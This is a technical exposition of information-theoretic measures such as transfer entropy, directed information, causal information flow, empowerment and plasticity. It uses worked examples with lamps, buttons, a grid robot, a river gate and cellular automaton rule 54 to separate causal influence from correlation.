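*Information Flows?*, the critique of transfer entropy mentioned earlier, rests on two examples with exclusive-or rules. In the first, a source produces a random bit at every step, and the target's next value is the exclusive-or of that bit and the target's current value. A push-button lamp works this way if every press toggles it. Suppose a program presses the button with probability 1/2 each minute, and the lamp's starting state is also random. The table shows how much information each history provides about the lamp's next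 state, which has an entropy of 1 bit.

| Known history | Bits about the lamp's next state |
|---|---|
| Lamp only | 0 |
| Button only | 0 |
| Lamp and button | 1 |
| Button, for someone who already knows the lamp (the transfer entropy) | 1 |
| Lamp, for someone who already knows the button | 1 |

The transfer entropy from the button to the lamp is therefore 1 bit. But if we accounted for the button's history first, we would attribute the whole bit to the lamp's own past. *Information Flows?* concludes that the bit belongs to neither source alone, and that transfer entropy overestimates the flow from the button. Granger causality for this lamp is 0, because neither history has any linear correlation with the lamp's next state.

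The second example is the staircase lamp from the background section, which lights when its two switches are in different positions. If two people set the switches at random every minute, the transfer entropy from each switch to the lamp is 0 bits, although both switches affect the lamp. Conditional transfer entropy, which also conditions on the other switch, is 1 bit for each. These two values add up to 2 bits, but the lamp has only 1 bit of entropy, so one cannot use them to divide the influence between the two people.

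### Synergy and partial information decomposition

It is tempting to think that conditioning on a variable subtracts its influence and leaves the rest. If that were true, conditioning could never increase mutual information, but in both examples it raises it from 0 to 1 bit. Partial information decomposition explains why. It divides what two sources reveal about a target into four parts:

- redundant information R, which either source provides by itself
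- unique information U₁, which only the first source provides
- unique information U₂, which only the second source provides
- synergy S, which the sources provide only together

The mutual information between the first source and the target is R + U₁. Conditioning on the second source removes the redundant information R and adds the synergy S, which gives U₁ + S. Transfer entropy is thus the agent's unique information plus its synergy with the outcome's past, and in the push-button example all of it is synergy.

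Williams and Beer (2011), in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*, argue that synergy is a genuine kind of influence. They call the unique part state-independent transfer and the synergy state-dependent transfer, and relate them to open-loop control, which works without observing the system, and closed-loop control, which adjusts to the system's current state. Someone who wants the push-button lamp on has to see whether it is already on, but can use an ordinary on-off switch without looking. The transfer entropy from a randomly operated control is 1 bit for both lamps, and an agent that can see the lamp has complete control over either one.

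The difference can matter in real data. Williams and Beer reanalysed the heart and breath recordings that Schreiber had used, which came from a patient with sleep apnoea. The state-independent part of the transfer entropy was consistent with zero in both directions, so the transfer entropy consisted of synergy and the delayed mutual information consisted of redundant information. Schreiber had therefore compared two measures of entirely different kinds of information. The heart rate gave the most information about the next breath reading when the patient's chest volume was low.

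However, there is no agreed way to calculate the four parts. The three measurable mutual informations (one for each source and one for both together) can't determine four unknowns, so one part has to be defined separately. *A Generative Model for Higher-Order Network Dynamics* (2026) defines the redundancy as the smaller of the two single-source values. For the coin-tossing boiler program, the room's past alone provides 0.044 bits, the boiler alone provides 0.459 bits, and the two together provide 0.585 bits. Under this definition, the transfer entropy of 0.54 bits is made up of 0.415 bits of unique information and 0.126 bits of synergy.

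*Modes of Information Flow* (James, Masante Ayala and colleagues, 2018) uses an idea from cryptography instead. It counts information as flowing from the source alone only if one person who sees the source's past and another who sees the target's present could agree on a key that stays secret from an eavesdropper who sees the target's past. The exact rate at which they could generate this key is hard to compute, so the paper uses an upper bound. For the push-button rule, this gives 0 bits of flow from the source alone and 1 bit of synergy.

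A simpler check needs no such definition. *Estimating measures of information processing during cognitive tasks* (2026) subtracts the delayed mutual information from the transfer entropy. This leaves synergy minus redundancy, so a positive result proves that some synergy is present. The result for the coin-tossing program is 0.08 bits.

### Directed information and interventions

Directed information is a related measure that also counts effects within the same time step. James Massey defined it in 1990, building on earlier work by Hans Marko, and engineers use it to find the capacity of channels with feedback. For n steps, it is

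I(Aⁿ→Yⁿ) = Σᵢ I(Aⁱ ; Yᵢ | Yⁱ⁻¹),

where Aⁱ stands for all actions up to and including step i, and Yⁱ⁻¹ for all outcomes before step i. Tsur and colleagues show that each term is the transfer entropy with the full history plus an instantaneous part, which is what the present action adds to the forecast of the present outcome.

Directed information also obeys a conservation law that Massey formulated:

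I(Aⁿ ; Yⁿ) = I(Aⁿ→Yⁿ) + I(Yⁿ⁻¹→Aⁿ).

The total mutual information between actions and outcomes is the directed information from actions to outcomes plus the directed information from earlier outcomes back to actions. Suppose ice forms at random on half of all days, and a program lights a warning lamp on any day that follows an icy one. Over ten days, the lamp reveals whether there was ice on each of the first nine, so the lamp and the ice share 9 bits of mutual information, all of which is directed information from the ice to the lamp.

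*Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus* (Raginsky, 2011) connects this backward term to the difference between observing a sequence of actions and imposing it. The paper shows that the average relative entropy between the two resulting predictions of the outcomes equals the directed information from outcomes back to actions. In the warning-lamp example, this directed information is 9 bits, because someone who watches the lamp for ten days learns whether there was ice on each of nine days, while someone who switches the lamp by hand learns nothing about the ice.

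If the backward term is zero, observing and intervening lead to the same predictions, so no experiment is needed. This is the case for an agent that chooses its actions by coin toss. But the result assumes that the random disturbances acting on different variables are independent, so the model has to include every common cause. In the imperfect heating program, for example, the boiler does not react to ice on earlier nights, so the backward term calculated from the boiler and ice records alone is zero. Yet observing the boiler gives 0.19 bits of information about that night's ice, while setting it gives none, because frost affects both the boiler and the ice.

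Raginsky therefore gives a more general definition for models with further variables. It defines the backward term as the difference between observing and intervening, which here is 0.19 bits, or 0 bits if one also conditions on the frost. Raginsky proves that for variables the action does not affect, such as the frost, the back-door formula from the previous section is valid exactly when this conditional term is zero. The theorem gives a precise condition for inferring causes from a record, but checking it requires a causal model, because the general definition contains interventional probabilities.

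### Prediction and causation

*Information Flows?* accepts transfer entropy as a measure of how much one time series reduces uncertainty about another, and objects only to interpreting that reduction as information that moved from one to the other. Lizier and Prokopenko defend it on similar grounds, as a measure of predictive transfer. A building owner who wants to forecast tomorrow's gas bill can use the transfer entropy from the program's log to the bill to decide whether to include the log in the forecast. This use doesn't depend on whether the program causes the bill or merely reacts to the same weather.

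Interpreting transfer entropy causally raises two problems, confounding and joint effects, and intervention solves only the first. *Information Flows?* conjectures that Ay and Polani's causal information flow has the same problem with joint effects, and the push-button lamp supports this. The program already presses the button at random, so an intervention changes nothing. As with the exclusive-or examples in the previous section, the causal information flow is 0 bits or 1 bit, depending on whether the lamp's current state is imposed. Experiments can show that the button affects the lamp, but not how much of a joint effect belongs to the button alone.

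Lizier and Prokopenko recommend first establishing which variables affect the outcome, with causal information flow where possible, and then computing transfer entropy only from those variables. They consider this restriction necessary even to call the result information transfer, because a variable with no effect on the outcome can still help to predict it if it correlates with a real cause.

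## Computing empowerment from the agent's available actions

Transfer entropy depends on what an agent did. Empowerment depends only on what its available actions would do, so two heating programs that control the same boiler have the same empowerment, even if one of them never touches it. For an agent in state s, the definition is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A ; S_later | s),

where A is a sequence of n actions and S_later is the state, or the sensor reading, that follows the sequence. The maximum runs over all ways of assigning probabilities to the sequences.

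The calculation starts from a table with a row for each action sequence and a column for each later state. Each entry is an interventional probability, p(s_later | do(a), s), found in the same ways as for causal information flow. The table ignores how the agent actually behaves, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats empowerment as a property of an agent's body and surroundings, and notes that a particular controller may use less than the full capacity.

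### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world, each action sequence leads to one later state. The mutual information then equals the entropy of the later state, which is largest when all reachable states are equally likely. Empowerment is therefore log₂ of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

Suppose a robot stands in the centre of a three-by-three grid of squares enclosed by walls. It can move north, east, south or west, or stay put, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. With one action it can reach five squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Two actions make 25 possible sequences, but many end in the same square. The robot can reach only the nine squares of the grid, so its empowerment over two actions is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The table shows the number of reachable squares and the empowerment for three starting positions.

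| Number of actions | Centre | Middle of a wall | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 squares, 2.32 bits | 4 squares, 2 bits | 3 squares, 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 9 squares, 3.17 bits | 7 squares, 2.81 bits | 6 squares, 2.58 bits |
| 3 | 9 squares, 3.17 bits | 9 squares, 3.17 bits | 8 squares, 3 bits |
| 4 | 9 squares, 3.17 bits | 9 squares, 3.17 bits | 9 squares, 3.17 bits |

Klyubin and colleagues did the same calculation in 2005 for a ten-by-ten maze. For sequences of five actions, empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, corresponding to 11 to 46 reachable squares. On an open field, the same robot could reach 61 squares.

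### Noisy worlds and the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

Counting outcomes no longer works if an action can have more than one. Suppose a program can either wait or press a worn button, and pressing rings a bell half the time. Two outcomes are possible, but the program can't reliably make the bell ring, so its empowerment is less than 1 bit.

Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published the standard method for such cases in 1972. It searches for the best action probabilities in four steps.

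1. Give every action the same probability. Other starting values also work, as long as none of them is zero, because the algorithm only multiplies probabilities and can't raise one from zero.
2. For each action, calculate how far its outcomes differ from the outcomes of the current mix of actions:

   D(a) = Σ p(s′ | do(a), s) log₂ [ p(s′ | do(a), s) / Σ_a′ p(a′) p(s′ | do(a′), s) ],

   where the outer sum runs over all later states s′.
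3. Multiply the probability of each action by 2 to the power D(a), then divide all the results by their sum so that they add up to 1.
4. Recalculate D(a) with the new probabilities. The average of D(a), weighted by those probabilities, is the current estimate of empowerment. Return to step 3 until the estimate stops changing.

For the worn button, the algorithm starts by giving waiting and pressing a probability of one half each, so the bell rings a quarter of the time. D is 0.42 bits for waiting and 0.21 bits for pressing, with an average of 0.31 bits. Pressing has the lower value because silence can follow it too. The algorithm therefore lowers the probability of pressing from 0.50 to 0.46, then to 0.44 and 0.43, until it settles at 0.40.

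At that point the bell rings a fifth of the time, and both actions have the same D of log₂(5/4), or about 0.32 bits, which is the program's empowerment. Comparing the actions' D values is a useful check on any result, because at the maximum every action with positive probability has a D equal to the capacity, and no unused action has a higher D.

### Which action probabilities to use

An even split between waiting and pressing gives 0.31 bits, only slightly less than the capacity, but uniform probabilities can fall much further short. Suppose the program has nine worn buttons that all ring the same bell. If it chooses uniformly among its ten actions, it presses a button nine times out of ten, and the mutual information falls to 0.09 bits, although the program has as much control over the bell as before. The capacity is still 0.32 bits. Uniform probabilities therefore make the result depend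 on how the analyst lists the actions, and maximizing over the probabilities avoids this.

Empowerment differs from causal information flow mainly in how it chooses action probabilities. Causal information flow weights each action by how often the agent takes it. The table compares the three options.

| Case | Actual policy (causal information flow) | Uniform | Maximising (empowerment) |
|---|---|---|---|
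| Reliable button, pressed 1% of the time | 0.08 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Reliable button, always pressed | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Worn button, pressed 1% of the time | 0.035 bits | 0.31 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Nine worn buttons, one of them pressed 1% of the time | 0.035 bits | 0.09 bits | 0.32 bits |

The most awkward case is the button that is always pressed. The bell rings all day because of the program, yet the flow is 0 bits, because an action that never varies can't explain variation in the outcome. Empowerment is 1 bit, but it would also be 1 bit if the program had never pressed the button. An owner should use the actual policy to measure how much the program's choices shaped the day's events, and the maximum to measure what the program could do if it behaved differently.

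Empowerment is the largest possible flow from a given starting state, so the flow under the agent's actual policy is a lower bound on it. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls this bound "on-policy empowerment". The name is convenient but can mislead, since the program that always presses its button has an on-policy empowerment of zero.

Belikov also points out that an agent can't change the empowerment of a given state, because the state, the world's dynamics and the available actions already determine it. In the literature, "maximising empowerment" usually means moving to states where empowerment is high. Salge and colleagues stress that the agent need not choose its actions with the probabilities that achieve the channel capacity. A robot that seeks empowerment in the small room would walk to the centre and could then stay there.

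Philosophers of biology have faced the same choice. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, used the idea that causes differ in how specific they are to their effects. For example, a thermostat dial with eight settings controls a room's temperature more finely than an on-off switch. In *Measuring Causal Specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) propose measuring this specificity with information theory, and show that it is not well defined without a probability distribution over the cause's states. If all eight settings are equally likely and each gives a different temperature, the dial's specificity is 3 bits. If the tenant never touches the dial, its specificity under the actual distribution is 0 bits.

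Griffiths and colleagues apply their measure to DNA and other factors in a simple model of how cells produce messenger RNA. The result again depends on which distribution is used. A gene that is identical in every cell of a body has a specificity of 0 bits under the actual distribution within that body, but a positive specificity if one considers the variants it could have had. Griffiths and colleagues also identify difficulties for the claim that genes are more specific causes than other cellular mechanisms, such as alternative splicing, by which a cell makes different messenger RNAs from one gene. Weber (2017), in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, argues that biologists can overcome these difficulties.

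### Horizon

Empowerment does not depend on the agent's habits, but it still depends on several choices by the analyst. One is the horizon, the number of actions in the sequence. In the three-by-three room, empowerment is higher in the centre than in the corner when the horizon is one or two actions. With four actions, the robot can reach every square from anywhere, so the difference disappears.

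An agent that can do everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer one state to another, a problem Salge and colleagues call the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". The same problem arises if the agent can perceive too much. If the robot's sensor also recorded every action the robot had taken, each action sequence would produce a different reading, and empowerment would be log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, per action in every square.

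A short horizon can miss limits and effects that only appear later. With a horizon of one action, a robot in the middle of a locked cell has the same empowerment as a robot on an open field if the walls are more than one step away. If a boiler takes three hours to warm a room, a program that controls it has no measured influence on the temperature over a two-hour horizon.

Klyubin and colleagues note that empowerment grows only logarithmically with the horizon on a uniform grid, but jumps when the horizon becomes long enough to include something new, such as an object the agent can move. One way to choose a horizon is therefore to calculate empowerment for several horizons and look for these jumps.

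In the maze, squares with high five-step empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to all other squares. This is surprising, because five-step empowerment depends only on the neighbourhood, while the average distance depends on the whole maze. It suggests that a short horizon can sometimes substitute for a long one. Nobody had worked out when this holds as of 2013, when Salge and colleagues reviewed the research, but they describe a case where it fails. A movable box beyond the horizon has no effect on the agent's empowerment, however important it is for what the agent could do later.

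Long horizons also take a lot of computation. With five actions per step, ten steps make almost ten million sequences. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut, proposed by Anthony and colleagues, that keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most to empowerment, then extends each from the state where it ends. A little noise improves the selection. It makes sequences with neighbouring endpoints harder to tell apart, so the method tends to select sequences that end far from each other.

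### The sensor that reads the outcome

Klyubin and colleagues showed how much the sensor matters by putting a box in the middle of a grid world. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether it could perceive it.

| | Agent perceives the box | Agent does not perceive the box |
|---|---|---|
| Box can move | Empowerment is higher near the box | Empowerment is the same everywhere |
| Box cannot move | Empowerment is lower near the box | Empowerment is lower near the box |

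If the agent can push the box and perceive it, two routes to the same square count as different outcomes when they leave the box in different places. Without the sensor, the agent can still move the box, but the calculation no longer counts where the box ends up. If the box cannot move, it only blocks the agent's path, and perceiving it makes no difference to empowerment.

Empowerment counts only the effects that an agent's own sensors can detect. This suits its original purpose of giving an agent a drive, but it is dangerous when measuring how much an agent could affect other people. If a heating program has only a room thermometer, its empowerment leaves out its effects on the gas bill and the pipes. To include them, the analyst has to replace the thermometer reading in the calculation with readings of the bill and the pipes.

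Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, make this choice explicit by using a matrix to select the parts of the future state that count. Their method deals with continuous quantities such as position and speed. A perfectly precise sensor would make the capacity infinite in this case, because even the smallest change in an action would produce a distinct reading. They therefore add noise to the sensor, limit the power of the actions and treat the effect of the actions as linear. For one action and one reading, their approximation comes to

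E = ½ log₂(1 + g²P / σ²),

where g is how much the reading changes per unit of action, P is the largest allowed average of the squared action, and σ² is the variance of the sensor noise.

For instance, if the boiler's effect g²P is 15 times the noise variance of the thermometer, the program has 2 bits of empowerment. Halving the thermometer's typical error raises this to 2.97 bits, although the boiler is the same. Two empowerment values for continuous systems are therefore comparable only if they were calculated for the same sensor noise.

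Shah and colleagues treat the actions of all other agents as noise in each agent's channel, so an agent loses empowerment when its neighbours interfere with it. An agent's calculated empowerment therefore depends on assumptions about how the others behave.

### Whether the current state is known

The next state of the push-button lamp from the previous section is the exclusive-or of its current state and the action. If the lamp is off, pressing the button turns it on and waiting leaves it off, so empowerment is 1 bit. Empowerment is also 1 bit if the lamp is on. But if the lamp's current state is random and unknown, the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whatever the program does, so empowerment is 0 bits.

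Chen and Prokopenko (2025), in *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, call these two calculations context-dependent and context-free empowerment. The context-dependent version finds the best action probabilities for each state separately, and one can then average the results over the states. The context-free version first averages the table of probabilities over the states and then finds a single maximum. An agent that uses empowerment to decide where to go needs the context-dependent version, because the context-free version gives one value for the whole world.

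Partial knowledge gives values in between. If an indicator shows the program the lamp's true state nine times in ten, the program's empowerment is 0.53 bits. In general, more information about the starting state can raise average empowerment but never lower it. Klyubin and colleagues require that the actions not affect any variable in this information, because conditioning on an effect of the actions would distort the channel.

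Causal information flow raises the same choice, but the answer is often clearer for empowerment because it depends on what the agent can observe before it acts. The program's empowerment is 0 bits if it cannot see the lamp and 1 bit if it can.

Belikov warns against a similar mistake with the actual policy. Suppose a robot always turns left in one room and right in another. Its actions share a lot of information with its current state, because they reveal which room it is in. But it takes only one action in each room, so the mutual information between its action and the next state, given the room, is zero. A reward based on the information shared between actions and the current state would train robots to show which room they are in by how they move.

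### Acting with and without feedback

The definition at the start of this section assumes that the agent chooses its whole sequence in advance and carries it out without looking. This is open-loop empowerment. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, developed a closed-loop version, in which each action can depend on what the agent has observed so far. It replaces mutual information with directed information:

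E_closed(s) = max Σ_t I(A₁, …, A_t ; S_t | S₀, …, S_{t−1}).

The maximum now runs over all policies that react to past states and actions. Ordinary mutual information would be wrong here because it would also count the world's influence on the agent, as with the warning lamp in the previous section.

Suppose the push-button lamp is behind a closed door and is equally likely to be on or off. The program opens the door and then either presses the button or doesn't. If it has to choose before opening the door, its empowerment over the lamp's final state is 0 bits. If it can look at the lamp before choosing, it can leave the lamp either on or off, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

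Empowerment also depends on whether the outcome is only the final state or the whole trajectory, the sequence of states leading to it. Even a blind press leaves 1 bit of information in the trajectory, because comparing the lamp before and after shows whether the program pressed. The program still can't control how the lamp ends up, so empowerment over trajectories can be high for an agent with no control over the final state.

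*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses closed-loop empowerment over whole trajectories. It shows that this value is always at least as high as the open-loop value, the value for the final state alone, and the directed information that an agent's actual behaviour generates. In a deterministic world, this empowerment equals log₂ of the number of distinguishable trajectories. With two actions from the centre of the three-by-three room, the robot can follow 21 trajectories, which gives 4.39 bits, compared with 3.17 bits for its final position.

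One can find this number without listing the action sequences. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) derives a recursion for the directed information from actions to states. If the agent can see the full state, and the next state depends only on the current state and action, the recursion can take the form

E_n(s) = max over p(a | s) of [ I(A ; S′ | s) + average of E_{n−1}(S′) ],

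where S′ is the next state and E₀ is zero. In words, the empowerment for n actions is the information from the next action plus the average empowerment that remains afterwards, under the action probabilities that make this sum largest. For ten actions in the small room, this takes at most 90 small maximisations, one for each square and step, instead of a table with almost ten million rows.

Feedback makes little difference to empowerment in deterministic worlds such as the maze, where an agent can predict everything it will observe, but it can make a large difference in noisy ones. Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that it would matter little in most scenarios. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) describes a grid world where it matters a lot. An agent that starts at the centre and acts without observing the results is more likely to be reset the longer its action sequence. Open-loop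 empowerment at the centre therefore falls quickly as the horizon grows, and the state with the highest open-loop empowerment is in a corridor in one corner. With feedback, empowerment at the centre grows with the horizon, and agents prefer to stay there. Because an open-loop calculation can rank states in the wrong order, it is a poor guide to what a reactive agent could do in an unpredictable environment.

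### Plasticity as the mirror of empowerment

Directed information can also be measured from the world to the agent. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* to define an agent's plasticity, which is how much its observations influence its actions. They first generalise directed information so that the observations and actions can come from any two time intervals. Plasticity is then the largest directed information from observations to actions over a chosen set of environments. An agent that ignores its observations has a plasticity of zero.

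In this framework, agents and environments are the same kind of object, since both receive signals and respond with signals. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. In a poker game between Alice and Bob, for example, Alice is Bob's environment, so her influence over his play is both her empowerment and his plasticity. An agent has no empowerment if its environment ignores its actions, however capable the agent is.

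Their other main result is a trade-off between empowerment and plasticity, which follows from a generalised form of Massey's conservation law. For one agent in one environment over the same stretch of time, the sum of the two cannot exceed the amount of information that either the actions or the observations can carry. If an agent makes ten choices between two actions, for instance, the sum is at most 10 bits, so an agent with 10 bits of one has 0 bits of the other.

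Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end the light changes at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse can learn a lot from the light but can't influence it. At the other end the lever controls the light completely. The rooms in between change gradually from the first case to the second.

Abel and colleagues define empowerment as a maximum over a chosen set of agents. In this result the set contains only one agent, so "empowerment" means the influence that agent actually exerts rather than its potential influence, as is usual. The theorem therefore does not imply that an agent loses potential influence by paying attention to its surroundings. For example, the program that runs the boiler exactly when the room is cold has high plasticity if the temperature is unpredictable, but its empowerment in the usual sense is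 unchanged.

*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) derives a recursion for plasticity and tests it in small simulated worlds. In a world with two states and two actions, the policy that maximises plasticity reaches about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment, measured for the policy the agent actually follows. Its empowerment is zero because it takes a fixed action in each state, so its actions provide no information beyond the state itself. The policy that maximises empowerment in the same world chooses at random in both states. In a larger world, the agent that maximised plasticity chose a room where every action took it to a random square over a room where it controlled its movements.

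## Testing whether a score reflects causation or correlation

A confounder cannot inflate causal information flow or empowerment when they are calculated from interventional probabilities. Mutual information and transfer entropy use observed probabilities, so they can be positive for an agent that has no influence. Conditional transfer entropy is zero for such an agent if the record contains every common cause of its actions and the outcome, but it can also be zero for an agent with a strong influence.

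### A gate that follows the forecast

Suppose the forecast for the coming hour is either rain or dry weather, each with probability 1/2, and is always right. A program opens a gate on a river if the forecast is rain and closes it otherwise, except that in 10% of hours, at random, it does the opposite. An hour later, a gauge reads high or low. In a rain-driven river, the gauge is high exactly when it has rained, and the gate has no effect. In a gate-driven river, the gauge is high exactly when the gate was open, whatever the weather.

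The table shows the gate's score in bits for both rivers, and for a program that never makes errors.

| Measure | Rain-driven, 10% errors | Gate-driven, 10% errors | Rain-driven, no errors | Gate-driven, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.53 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Transfer entropy | 0.53 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Transfer entropy conditioned on the forecast | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal information flow, nothing imposed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
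| Causal information flow, forecast imposed | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Empowerment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Capacity calculated from logged probabilities | 0.53 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the rain-driven river, the gauge has an entropy of 1 bit. Somebody who sees the gate can guess the gauge reading correctly nine times in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Transfer entropy is also 0.53 bits, because each hour's weather is independent of the last and old gauge readings do not help. Somebody who has read the forecast already knows what the gauge will show, so conditioning on the forecast reduces the transfer entropy to 0. If a coin toss sets the gate, the gauge still follows the rain, so causal information flow and empowerment are 0 too.

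In the gate-driven river, the gate determines the gauge, and most of the measures give 1 bit. Conditional transfer entropy gives only 0.47 bits, because the forecast predicts the gauge 90% of the time. Ay analyses a general form of this example, in which the forecast's share and the gate's share (here 0.53 and 0.47 bits) always add up to 1 bit. The gate's share shrinks as the program follows the forecast more closely. It is 0.08 bits if the program makes 1% errors, and 1 bit if the program ignores the forecast and picks at random. The score therefore rises as the program gets worse at its job, even though the gate's effect on the river stays the same.

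With no errors, conditional transfer entropy is 0 for both rivers and their records are identical, so no calculation that uses only the record can tell them apart. Janzing and colleagues describe the same failure for any cause that copies a common cause, and show that causal information flow fails in the same way when the common cause is imposed. With nothing imposed, causal information flow still differs between the two rivers, but finding it requires moving the gate against the forecast or knowing how the river works.

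Ay's own measure, which excludes information that a mechanism does not use, gives the gate 0 bits in the rain-driven river no matter how closely the program follows the forecast. But the measure is extremely sensitive to small influences. Ay gives an example in which an output almost always copies one input and very rarely copies another. Similarly, if the river gauge followed the gate instead of the rain in one hour in a million, the gate's score would rise from 0 to 0.53 bits when the gate is the first input in the chain rule, and nearly all of that score would reflect correlation.

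### When empowerment is causal

For the rain-driven river, every entry in empowerment's table of interventional probabilities is one half, because the gauge is equally likely to be high or low wherever somebody sets the gate. If an analyst fills in the table from the program's log instead, the entries are 0.9 and 0.1. That table has a capacity of 0.53 bits, so the program appears to have control that it lacks. Maximising over action probabilities does not correct the error, because it leaves the table's entries unchanged.

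Even without a common cause, logged probabilities can mislead if the readings influence the actions, as they do for any agent that reacts to its surroundings. Salge and colleagues require analysts to rule this out too. Suppose a program opens the gate whenever the gauge is high, the gauge keeps its reading for another hour nine times in ten, and the gate has no effect. In the log, the probability of a high reading an hour later is again 0.9 when the gate is open and 0.1 when it is closed, which gives a false 0.53 bits. Transfer entropy is correctly 0 here because it takes the current gauge reading into account.

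If the log includes the forecast, the analyst can fix this by making separate tables for hours with rain and dry forecasts, then calculating a capacity for each. In the rain-driven river, the gate makes no difference within either table, so both capacities are 0. In the gate-driven river, both are 1 bit. This is a better measure of the gate's influence than the 0.47 bits from conditional transfer entropy, because capacity does not depend on how often the program went against the forecast.

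The result does depend on there being some hours in which the gate and the forecast disagreed. With 1% errors, a season of 4,000 hours contains about 40 of them, and they affect the result heavily. Janzing and colleagues note that channel capacity has this weakness in general, because it counts the effects of rare inputs, which are hard to estimate from sparse data. For that reason, they prefer mutual information as a starting point.

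### Common causes missing from the record

Now suppose nobody recorded the forecast. The log from the rain-driven river shows the gate and the gauge agreeing in nine hours out of ten. A gate-driven river whose gauge is wrong in one hour out of ten would produce the same kind of log. Mutual information and transfer entropy are 0.53 bits for both rivers, but the causal information flow is 0 bits for the rain-driven river and 0.53 bits for the gate-driven one. A longer log would not help determine which value is right.

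Chicharro and Ledberg (2012), in *When Two Become One*, describe this problem in neuroscience. If neuron B's voltage tends to rise just after neuron A fires, A's firing may have caused the rise, or both neurons may receive the same input. An experimenter can settle the question by injecting current into A to make it fire and checking whether B still responds.

*Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025) compares transfer entropy with interventions in two simulated systems, each with three variables that move under random forces. The transfer entropy calculation leaves out the third variable, as if it were unobserved. In both systems, the result suggests that the first variable drives the second and not the reverse. Setting the variables from outside leads to the same conclusion in one system. In the other, the conclusion is wrong because the unobserved variable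 drives both of the others over longer timescales.

Conditioning on an inaccurate record of a common cause only partly corrects the score. If the log of the forecast is wrong in 10% of hours, the conditional transfer entropy from the gate to the gauge in the rain-driven river is 0.21 bits instead of 0. The gate's position helps correct the errors in the log, so it improves the prediction of the gauge even though the gate doesn't affect the river.

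### Two chains with the same record

Records can also be ambiguous when there is no outside cause. In Ay and Polani's example, two cells swap states at every step, which could happen because each copies the other or because each inverts itself. Transfer entropy is 0 bits in both cases, while causal information flow is 1 bit for copying and 0 bits for inverting. When somebody changes one cell from outside, the other takes on the new value at the next step if it copies, but continues as before if it inverts itself.

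The 1-bit result depends on which states are imposed. Ay and Polani write the flow with the receiving cell's whole past imposed, but that formula gives 0 bits after the first step. The sending cell copied its current state from the receiving cell's previous state, so imposing that previous state also fixes the sending cell's current state. Imposing only the receiving cell's current state gives the 1 bit they report.

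A single accident could reveal the mechanism without a planned experiment. If a fault put both cells in state 1, cells that copy each other would stay at 1, while cells that invert themselves would both switch to 0 and keep alternating together. The program's errors in the gate example are similarly useful because they show what happens when two things that normally occur together do not.

Transfer entropy is positive if the cells make errors, but it can then fall as the causal influence grows. Ay studies a related system in which one cell drives both itself and its neighbour. At each step, both cells take the opposite of the driving cell's state, with independent errors. With 10% errors, the causal information flow from the driving cell to its neighbour is 0.53 bits, and the transfer entropy is at most 0.33 bits. With 1% errors, the flow rises to 0.92 bits, but the transfer entropy falls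 to at most 0.11 bits. With no errors, the flow is 1 bit and the transfer entropy is 0 bits. As errors become rarer, the neighbour's own past predicts the driving cell's state better, so the driving cell's past adds less information about what the neighbour will do next.

### The test on cellular automaton rule 54

Lizier and Prokopenko compared the measures in a larger system whose causes they knew exactly, a cellular automaton called rule 54. In it, a cell changes its state if at least one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise keeps it. The rule produces a background pattern that repeats every four steps, and structures called gliders that travel across it and collide. Lizier and Prokopenko measured how much each cell affects its neighbour on the right, both on average and for individual cells at individual moments.

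| Measure | Past states of the receiving cell | Average (bits) | Highest local value (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy | 16 | 0.080 | 7.93 |
| Transfer entropy conditioned on the other neighbour | 16 | 0.193 | 9.22 |
| Transfer entropy conditioned on the other neighbour | 1 | 0.521 | 1.17 |
| Causal information flow, other direct causes imposed | 1 | 0.523 | 1.07 |

The flow is close to half a bit because of the rule. A cell always changes when its right neighbour is 1, so the left neighbour determines whether it changes only when the right neighbour is 0. With random, independent cells, that would happen half the time, and the flow would be exactly 0.5 bits.

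In Lizier and Prokopenko's cellular automaton, transfer entropy is almost zero in the repeating background, because a cell's 16 past states are enough to predict most of it. It is high along the gliders, which a cell's own past does not predict. Causal information flow is about as high in the background as in the gliders, because the same rule operates everywhere and changing a cell would change its neighbours in either place. Lizier and Prokopenko consider both results correct. They say transfer entropy shows where the automaton transmits something new, while causal information flow shows which cells affect which. *Information Flows?* disputes this use of transfer entropy and lists cellular automata among the topics on which earlier studies need to be re-examined.

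With only one past state, conditional transfer entropy is 0.521 bits, almost the same as the information flow of 0.523 bits. The receiving cell's next state depends directly only on its own latest state and those of its two neighbours, so both calculations now account for the same variables. This is encouraging for anyone who has only recorded data, but the match depends on choosing exactly the right variables and on the automaton producing all the necessary combinations of three neighbouring cells.

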